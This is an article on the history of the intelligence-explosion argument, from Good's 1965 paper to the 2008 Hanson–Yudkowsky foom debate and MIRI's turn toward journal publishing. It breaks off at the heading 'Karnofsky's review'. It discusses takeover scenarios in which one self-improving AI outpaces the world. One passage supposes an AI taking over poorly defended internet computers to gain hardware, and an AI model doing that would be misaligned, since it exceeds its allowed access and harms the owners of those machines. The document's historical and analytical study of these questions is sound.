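# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the academic debate on AI takeoff in the 2010s

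## The idea of an intelligence explosion and who discussed it before 2010

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, from roughly the human level to far beyond it, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For most of the next forty-five years, people argued about it outside academic journals. In the 2000s, much of the argument involved a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Between 2010 and 2017, the idea was discussed in philosophy journals, academic volumes and an Oxford University Press book, and philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists and AI researchers published responses.

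### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from a definition and needed only a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

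Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in 1993, but the philosopher David Chalmers ended his quotation just before it in his 2010 article, which did the most to bring the argument to academic readers.

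Step 4 needs a further argument, because a machine that designs better than humans do might still fail to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010) supplied one in *The Singularity*. If the first such machine is a better designer than humans, it can design something better than anything humans can design. If humans designed that machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine actually does what it is capable of.

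Even with the link in place, the argument shows only that each machine is more intelligent than the last. It doesn't establish how large the gains are or how long each one takes. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third 5 per cent more intelligent than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Intelligence would keep rising but never exceed the first machine's by more than about 21 per cent. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this as the machines improve, and much of the later academic dispute is about whether they would.

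Good wrote from Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and most of his paper is about how brains and machines might represent meaning. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. The paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, an opening that later writers on AI risk would hardly have chosen. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute from 2011 to 2015, traced the idea of an intelligence explosion further back in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He noted that Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that Good himself had described the explosion in 1959, without yet naming it.

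### The vocabulary

Superintelligence means intelligence far above that of the best humans in nearly every field. Chalmers calls it AI++ and suggests that it would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own design or builds a better successor, so that the system making the improvements keeps getting better.

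Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people disagree about how long it would last and whether one project or the whole economy would advance. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one decades. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, posted to a mailing list a conference press release that included the question of whether the change would be a "soft (gradual) or hard (rapid) take off" (Yudkowsky 2006, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*). In a local takeoff, a single project gets far ahead of everyone else, while in a distributed one the whole economy advances together as many firms and machines trade improvements. Yudkowsky devoted a section of a 2013 report to this distinction. It is independent of duration, since an economy full of AI systems could in principle advance very fast with no project in the lead.

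A separate argument concerns speed alone. Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers with every two years of their own working time, and these engineers are human-level AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, though Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

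This "speed explosion" requires only that machines become faster, not more intelligent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) doubted that greater speed was equivalent to greater intelligence, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Most people called all this the "singularity", but they used the word for several different things. Its first recorded use in this connection is in a 1958 article by Stanislaw Ulam, who reported a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge introduced the modern term in a 1983 opinion piece and spread it with his 1993 paper, which he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took it to a mass audience in 2005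 with *The Singularity Is Near*.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the users into three schools, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, but that people intuitively expect the coming decades to bring only as much change as the last few did. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date inventions in advance. In the 2006 press release, Kurzweil predicted that machines would pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes them for human) in 2029.

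Vinge's school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction, and different in kind from a world that just has better gadgets. Its strong claim is that the future will also be wholly unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart. For example, anyone who could predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play chess at Deep Blue's level.

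The third school is the intelligence explosion, in which Yudkowsky listed Good and himself. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Machines are only one way to create this loop, since people with brain-computer interfaces might also use their improved minds to design better interfaces. For the strong claim, Yudkowsky supposed that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass triggers more than one other. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about nine more before the chain dies out, but if it is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it meets a physical limit.

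Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three views together, although only their core claims support one another and their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who thought nobody could predict that far ahead, and Good, who expected progress to rise above the trend once machines took over the research.

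Yudkowsky's three schools are more useful for sorting claims than people. Vinge, the leading member of the event-horizon school, used ideas from all three. In his 1993 paper, he approvingly quoted Good as having caught "the essence of the runaway". He also used hardware trends to estimate when the event would happen, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Three years after Yudkowsky's essay, Chalmers took Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not a speed explosion comes with it.

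The early forecasts did not help the subject's reputation. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky extended hardware trends to predict a singularity in 2021, but he disowned both the date and the method well before that year. The period Vinge predicted has not yet ended.

### The institute, the Oxford centre and the blogs

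Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. Its first official purpose, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the institute launched a programming language, Flare, for this work, but cancelled it in 2003. During these years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and "Friendly" came to refer to a hard technical problem. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Two years later it widened its stated purpose to include fostering a community of researchers.

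MIRI's first large donor was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and then joined its board of advisers. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, which covers the organisation's whole history, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000 and the entrepreneur Brian Cartmell's at $146,700.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It was funded by the technology author James Martin, who gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of that gift paid for FHI, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, recalls that FHI had three salaried research staff besides the director and, as part of a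 university, was under strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. FHI's researchers had written 40 journal papers by July 2007, but their early focus was the ethics of human enhancement. FHI's members worried about risk from AI for years before it became a core part of their academic research, around 2011.

The two groups met on Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in November 2006 as part of FHI's outreach. Its main writers were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, in the hope of finding and training others to do it. In late 2008 he and Hanson used the blog to debate how a takeoff would go. In February 2009 his posts became the initial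 content of a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong also helped the institute recruit, and many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute there.

### The Singularity Summits

From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first one at the university on 13 May 2006, and the co-sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. Entry was free. A commenter under Yudkowsky's announcement of a later meeting, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), put the cost at $110,000, all paid by the institute and sponsors.

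After that the price went up. Emerson (2007) advertised two days for $50 in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, and explained that the low price was meant to draw a crowd. Ticket sales reportedly brought in about $50,000. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned his readers that registration would cost "actual money this year", because the earlier Summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers. Thiel and other donors added two dollars for every dollar of registration income. A weekend ticket cost $498 by October 2009, when Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 people at the 92nd Street Y in New York.

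Forbes described the Singularity Summit's audience as focused on technology and the future, but the speakers included academic researchers. MIRI's page on the summit lists talks by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Peter Norvig in 2007, and by the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the psychologist Gary Marcus in 2009. The programme also included talks on longevity, venture capital and quantum computing, so speaking there does not show that someone believed in an intelligence explosion or had studied the argument for one. Chalmers spoke in 2009, and he says that the invitation spurred him to think further about the questions in his 2010 article.

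### The academic exceptions

In that article Chalmers remarked that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not taken the great interest in the singularity that might be expected of them. The discussion had gone on in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suspected that the idea had put academics off because it seemed speculative, and he thought their resistance was a shame. Uziel Awret repeated the point two years later in his introduction to a journal symposium on the article.

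Chalmers lists his exceptions in one footnote. They are writings by Bostrom (1998 and 2003), Hanson (2008), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005) and the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998), FHI's activities, and two symposia that Hofstadter organised, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

The Indiana meeting, on 6 March 1999, was titled "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?". It was announced as a discussion of whether the forecasts in several recent books were "the sublimest of hokum" or something to take seriously; the announcement survives in a mailing-list digest by Kambouris, Meister and Witmer (1999), *12.0431 millennarian dooms*. Hofstadter gave the welcome, and the panel included Indiana professors of computer science, psychology, sociology and English. More than 300 people came. In his Los Angeles Times column *Are Computers on a Pathway to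 Replace the Human Species?*, Gary Chapman credited the event to another panellist, the information scientist Rob Kling, and reported that Kling's main objection was economic. Kling argued that the companies that build machines want robot arms and expert systems for narrow jobs, so it was unclear who would pay for a general superintelligence.

Hofstadter's Stanford symposium followed in April 2000. The speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec, the computer scientist Bill Joy and John Holland, who pioneered genetic algorithms. The Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online* called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

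Both symposia, however, mainly took up Kurzweil and Moravec's question of whether computing power would overtake the brain by growing at its usual exponential rate. This question concerns what Yudkowsky calls accelerating change rather than Good's feedback loop, which had therefore received even less academic attention than Chalmers's footnote implies.

### Who checks what

Academics also gave little weight to much of the existing writing because of where it had appeared. A blog post can be published without anyone's approval. Readers can object publicly within the hour, but the author need not answer or revise the post. A book chapter needs approval from the volume's editors, who often invited it and may or may not send it to outside readers. Good's paper was a chapter of this kind, in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, edited by Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff.

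The review of conference papers varies by field. In computer science, several reviewers usually read the full paper and accept or reject it by a deadline, which leaves little time for rewriting. In other fields, organisers may see only an abstract. At a refereed journal, an editor sends the manuscript to independent specialists, usually anonymous, who can recommend rejection or ask for changes and then check the revised version. This can take a year or more. The Australian National University's research database lists Chalmers's article as peer-reviewed. Referees judge whether an argument is coherent and addresses the existing literature, so a speculative claim can pass review and still be false.

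## The 2008 blog debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. They had traded posts on the question in June. MIRI later collected the exchange, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, in the e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

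Early in the debate, Hanson wrote that both men thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, expected its impact and risk to be almost unprecedented, and wanted some people to start work on making it friendly. Hanson expected the first such machines to be whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular brains, detailed enough to reproduce their behaviour. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build an AI directly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

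Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He noticed that most of his critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected mainly to the idea that the takeoff would all happen in one place.

### What recursion changes

Yudkowsky began with a history of what he called optimization, the search for rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection did this first and human brains did it later. In both cases the searcher stayed almost the same while its products improved. Evolution got from microbes to cats with few changes to its own procedure, the clearest being sex. Humans invented writing and science with brains that had hardly changed since before farming.

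An AI could break this pattern. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the AI uses the method it is trying to improve. It can put the new method into its own code and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared the difference to reinvesting interest. If a bondholder spends the interest each year, the total received after time *t* is *y* = *mt*, which grows linearly. Buying more bonds with the interest makes growth proportional to the amount already there, so d*y*/d*t* = *my* and the total grows exponentially. He argued that human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially while brains stayed the same, so it should grow faster still once the knowledge could improve the thinker. He did not believe that anyone could forecast a real AI by solving such equations, and he made only qualitative predictions.

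Recursive self-improvement can also stall. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. In Yudkowsky's example, the first pass brings a 20 per cent speed-up, further passes raise the total to 24 and then 24.8 per cent, and the total never exceeds 25 per cent. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules, but it too ran out of improvements.

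Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to either stall or take off, because steady, moderate growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He again compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each fission caused on average 1.0006 more, barely above the one needed to sustain the reaction, yet the radiation doubled every two minutes.

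Yudkowsky's evidence that returns would not diminish too sharply came from evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection produced them within a few million years of the split from chimpanzees, without needing exponentially more time for each step. Hanson answered that comparing brain sizes was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. The objection is a good one, because brain size is only an input to intelligence, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the intelligence that resulted.

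### Why progress could jump, and stay in one place

Yudkowsky thought several things could make an AI's progress uneven as well as fast. One was insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He expected an especially large jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, because it could then work on every part of its own design.

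Yudkowsky also argued that an AI could suddenly gain hardware. He imagined one improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It might then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or find a legal way to rent many more. Brains in the human lineage took about five million years to grow fivefold, he wrote, whereas an AI that succeeded might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Since the AI would use some of that hardware to improve itself, the gain could push it past the point where improvements sustain one another.

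One project's improvements would not put it in the lead if everyone else could copy them. Yudkowsky thought they could not, mainly because AI systems of the time had little in common. Two AIs with different designs would store what they learned in different forms, so neither could simply load the other's knowledge or install its code changes. He had been to conferences on general AI and found it hard to imagine any two of the proposed designs exchanging what they had learned. He thought an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI with a different design.

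He also argued that small leads matter more as a project depends less on outsiders. A firm that produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses gains little from working 50 per cent better, since its total progress rises by only half a per cent. A project that does nearly all its own research keeps nearly all the benefit. Yudkowsky imagined emulated researchers running at 10,000 times human speed on very advanced computers, so that a one-day lead would be worth about 27 years of their work. He said he did not expect this scenario, but used it to show how unstable such a race would be.

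He added that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, humans would gain little, because biological brains cannot install them. A distributed takeoff could therefore be as dangerous to humanity as a local one.

### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, that was seeking venture capital. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use each round of better tools to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. If UberTool sounded implausible, he asked, why was a small team of self-improving AIs more plausible?

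Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for improving computers. His team built a working system, and in 1968 showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone which tools would matter, and he led a skilled group devoted to making them improve each other. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

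Yudkowsky replied that a mouse was not recursive enough. He argued that word processing makes typing easier, but the hard work of finding good sentences and arguments happens in the brain, which Engelbart could not change. If typing matters only a tenth as much as Engelbart supposed, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

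This reply explains why Engelbart failed but does not show that an AI would succeed. It does identify something Hanson's example could not test, because no past firm could redesign its own researchers' minds.

### The growth-mode forecast

Hanson based his own forecast on the history of growth. He wrote that long periods of steady growth had given way to much faster ones on a few occasions, with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The growth rate rose about a hundredfold at the change to farming, he wrote. Extending the pattern, he thought another transition might already be overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

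A world economy growing by 4 per cent a year doubles in about 18 years. If it instead doubled every month, it would grow about 200 times as fast, or about 900 times as fast if it doubled every week. This fits Hanson's statement that the next mode would be two or three orders of magnitude faster. Doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger within a year.

Later commentators have often called Hanson's view gradual. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for example, likens the change he expected to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. His forecast was gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. He was also unsure of it, giving a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

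He drew a second lesson from the same history, about who gains from a transition. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any rivals, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller advantages. Hanson attributed the difference to leaks of information. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind human brains, but people could imitate a neighbour's farm or factory. He expected AI to be closer to the later cases, because firms would share standards, buy from one another and learn about rivals' methods. In his emulation scenario, he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

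Shulman questioned this even for emulations. A government with a lead could scan a few loyal experts, copy them by the million and run them at high speed, giving it a workforce with unusually similar aims. He added that intelligence agencies and armies had kept secrets for long periods when their people believed in the cause. Hanson replied that profit-seeking firms would choose people for their skills rather than extreme loyalty, and that even twins fight and ideological movements split.

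The argument also depended on speed. If rivals need months to copy an improvement, they can stay close to a leader that doubles its ability every year, but not to one that doubles it every hour. Hanson acknowledged this when he wrote that the claim he found hardest to believe was that growth would be fast enough to outpace rivals' lead times and reactions.

### A few insights or a lot of content

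In his closing post of 7 December, Hanson traced the disagreement to the distinction between an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, meaning the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. He argued that if AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A runaway project would need many architectural insights close together. He calculated that twenty of them, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he still thought nowhere near enough to take over the world. He also recalled seeing mostly variations on a few old architectural ideas in his own nine years as a computer researcher.

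The two men disagreed most sharply about Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and suggested that Yudkowsky, given how much he admired EURISKO, should take its inventor's conclusion seriously. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought.

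Yudkowsky considered almost all of that knowledge fake. He wrote that a trainer might teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but nobody could explain the fact to it, and a chimpanzee's mind was far more sophisticated than Cyc. He also thought the comparison with chimpanzees showed the power of architecture, because the human brain has much the same gross structure as theirs yet supports science and industry. Hanson compared minds to cities and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that New York is valuable because of countless details that fit together, and that nobody could make another fifty-mile square equally valuable by discovering a deep theory of cities.

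Neither comparison does much to resolve the disagreement. Yudkowsky admitted that the human advantage might come from many changes over several million years rather than from one missing part, which would bring his example closer to Hanson's view. The comparison with a city assumes that there is no compact theory of minds, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether to trust history or theory

A disagreement about method lay behind this. Hanson preferred ideas that researchers had tested on familiar cases, and relied most on the study of economic growth, where hundreds of people had spent decades comparing models with data. He argued that it was too easy to invent a concept that seemed to fit a distant and unusual event. Yudkowsky answered that a trend is reliable only while its causes hold. Human engineers thinking at human speed had produced the steady improvement in computer chips, so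 he considered the past trend a poor guide to what would happen once the chips did the engineering. When the causes change, he thought, the best anyone can do is reason about the new ones and draw rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He argued that if changes to the process of optimization matter most, they should coincide with the largest increases in growth, and that they did not. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but could hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to predict growth rates, and that ordinary inventions could also have large effects by making others possible. This defended the theory against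 Hanson's objection, but it meant that few past events could count against it. Hanson asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next acceleration if none had caused the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky asked in return whether chips would have improved at the same pace after 1970 if that year's computers could already have run human-speed researchers, as in the speed explosion. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written that included machine workers. Yudkowsky fairly objected that its workers became cheaper over time but never faster than humans. Hanson said that economists normally combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky answered that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. A standard model can leave out the factor in dispute, and its long use elsewhere doesn't show that the omission is harmless here.

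### The 2011 debate and the e-book

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In spring 2012 Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala to summarise and analyse the whole dispute, and Sotala released a draft that November. The 2013 e-book contains his final version, a transcript of the live debate, and a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case more formally. A post about the book on the economics site Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on gradual, decentralised change, but its author was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

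The blog allowed faster replies and corrections than a journal would have. Shulman could join in within the day, and Hanson rewrote a sentence and extended a list after Yudkowsky objected in the comments. When Yudkowsky wrote that economists did not study where discoveries come from, Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the research on endogenous growth, which does study this. Yudkowsky withdrew the claim, read some of the papers, and returned ten days later with criticisms of them.

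The same freedom let the central argument go unstated for a long time. Hanson asked for the best available presentation of it, got none, and summarized Yudkowsky's position himself. Yudkowsky corrected the summary in a comment he described as rushed. When asked why Lenat's theory was wrong, he replied with the titles of five earlier posts. He called one of his estimates of the computing power a mind needs a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". Hanson told him that his claim about evolution and diminishing returns would be publishable if it held up, though journals would want more analysis than he had shown.

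Anyone citing the debate also has to choose between the original blog posts and the e-book. The e-book makes minor updates and corrections, includes only some of the comments, and does not strictly follow the order in which the posts were written. For example, it places Hanson's February 2010 post about cities among those from December 2008. The web address for the e-book's "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" still reads "optimization and the singularity".

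### Which predictions can now be judged

Hanson's guess that emulation would come first was wrong. As of 2026, general-purpose AI systems are in wide use, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Yudkowsky was right about the order and about broad abilities tending to arrive together. He had argued that a system able to do biology research like a human would need a mind that could learn many other jobs. Developers now sell single models that write software, translate and answer scientific questions.

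Neither man foresaw that developers would build today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, with limited understanding of how the networks work inside. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that one could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and those systems did not grow out of Cyc. But he had also said that an AI would need to inherit much of humanity's accumulated content, and training on human writing passes on a vast amount of it. Yudkowsky had expected insight into intelligence to matter more than it has. A commenter on his post *Hard Takeoff* objected that he seemed to think AI would be mostly "written in the code", and most of what today's models can do comes from training instead.

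Hanson's expectations about sharing have held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky thought programmers would usually find it easier to have each new AI learn from scratch than to import what another had learned. Developers now routinely start from models that others have trained, and most of the leading models use variants of one architecture. Several leading companies have stayed close to one another in the capability of their models.

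Yudkowsky said in advance that one outcome would count partly against him. In this scenario, programmers with only partial insight would build a system that did many things well but could not redesign itself. It would already use huge amounts of hardware, and would improve fairly smoothly because researchers kept working on it. He thought this unlikely, but it describes the progress of large language models up to the mid-2020s well. He did rule out the same smooth progress continuing well past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. That prediction is harder to judge, because current systems surpass experts at some tasks and fall short at others, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. No system has yet gone from obscurity to world dominance in weeks, and the world economy still takes years to double. Hanson's forecast allowed a century for his transition, and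 most of that century remains.

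## The dispute over publishing in academic journals, 2008 to 2013

In 2008, the year of his blog debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also published two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. One was about biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. In the other, on AI, he treated a large, sudden jump in machine intelligence as both probable and the cautious thing to plan for. A commenter on the 2011 LessWrong post *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* said that other writers had by then cited each chapter more often than Yudkowsky's much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning.

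But these were chapters in a book that an ally had co-edited. Ten years after its founding, the institute had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. Luke Muehlhauser pointed this out on LessWrong in 2011, several months before he became the institute's director. FHI, which was five years younger, already had dozens of journal papers.

### Muehlhauser's case for journals

Muehlhauser had read most of the literature on machine ethics, which studies how to make machines behave morally. He thought that on the most important questions it had not yet reached the point where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. He put this down partly to the institute, which had never presented its ideas in the form that academics expected, and gave five reasons to start:

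1. Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would find the institute more credible.
2. Its views would look less like those of a cult.
3. Short papers with good references could answer basic questions, such as why programmers should not simply tell an AI to maximise human happiness. At the time, the answers were spread over dozens of blog posts that depended on one another.
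4. Able specialists who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or who had no time for unreviewed work, might help to solve the problem.
5. Publication would invite criticism, and some of it would be valid.

Only the fifth reason for publishing is that it could help the institute find out whether it was wrong. The other reasons are mostly based on the assumption that its ideas were good and its audience was too small.

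Muehlhauser admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal, and said he was passing on advice from published authors. According to this advice, the easiest way to get published was to be a respected academic at a major university, or to find a co-author who was. Anyone else should read hundreds of articles to learn the style, use established terms, and begin the paper by explaining how other people had answered the question. They should then send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discussed, and try less prestigious journals first.

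His worked example was Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky introduced the term "volition" with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wrongly guesses that the diamond is in box A will choose box A, but their volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

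Muehlhauser replied that philosophers already had a precise vocabulary for this. They would say the person wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and they had written a great deal about what people would want if fully informed. He also found that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting a mistake about means, as with the boxes, and for changing the ends themselves, as might happen if people had grown up together for longer. A journal would expect the author to distinguish these two uses or defend combining them.

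Using academic vocabulary connected Yudkowsky's proposal with existing criticism almost at once, which years of discussion on the institute's own sites had not done. In the comments, Muehlhauser explained that an academic would recognise the proposal as an "idealized preference" theory of value, notice that it answered none of the usual objections to such theories, and probably stop reading. Wei Dai, a regular critic of the proposal on LessWrong, searched for the term and found that some of his own objections were standard ones. Muehlhauser then said he did not know whether Yudkowsky's version could overcome them.

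### The case against

Yudkowsky challenged Muehlhauser in the same comments, asking whether, after publishing a paper so that academics could discuss it "without losing face", one would have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand the ideas. Several readers disagreed, and one was baffled that he could mean it, given how often he cited academic philosophers. Yudkowsky explained that he had just given up on a paper about full information after a couple of pages. He accepted that Bostrom wrote clearly and that his own 2004 paper needed rewriting.

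He also had a better objection, that philosophers were the wrong audience. He wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers on general AI. Muehlhauser answered that those researchers read journals too, and named *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. A member of the institute also raised a practical obstacle, writing that only he and Carl Shulman could produce such papers and that he was busy with a book.

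Soon afterwards Muehlhauser himself set out the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that online articles seemed to have had more readers and influence than comparable journal articles, which required a lot of time, money and expertise. He added that editors and reviewers could be biased or averse to new ideas, and that it was easier to work with established academics, as Shulman was doing.

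As an example of influence without journals, one commenter cited a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers who had named three inspirations for a dissertation: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's self-published *Creating Friendly AI*. The student had discussed Yudkowsky most. Other commenters defended peer review. One said that reviewers' criticisms usually turn a pretty good paper into a really good one. Review also stops authors from misdescribing their opponents or citing only the work that suits them, which readers from outside the specialty could not detect.

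The commenters then argued about Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. His example shows that important work can succeed without a journal, but it is a weak precedent for the institute's arguments. Other mathematicians already knew Perelman as a serious mathematician and could check every step of his proof. Nobody could check a forecast about self-improving machines that way, so readers had to rely more on signs that someone competent had examined it.

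### Karnofsky's review

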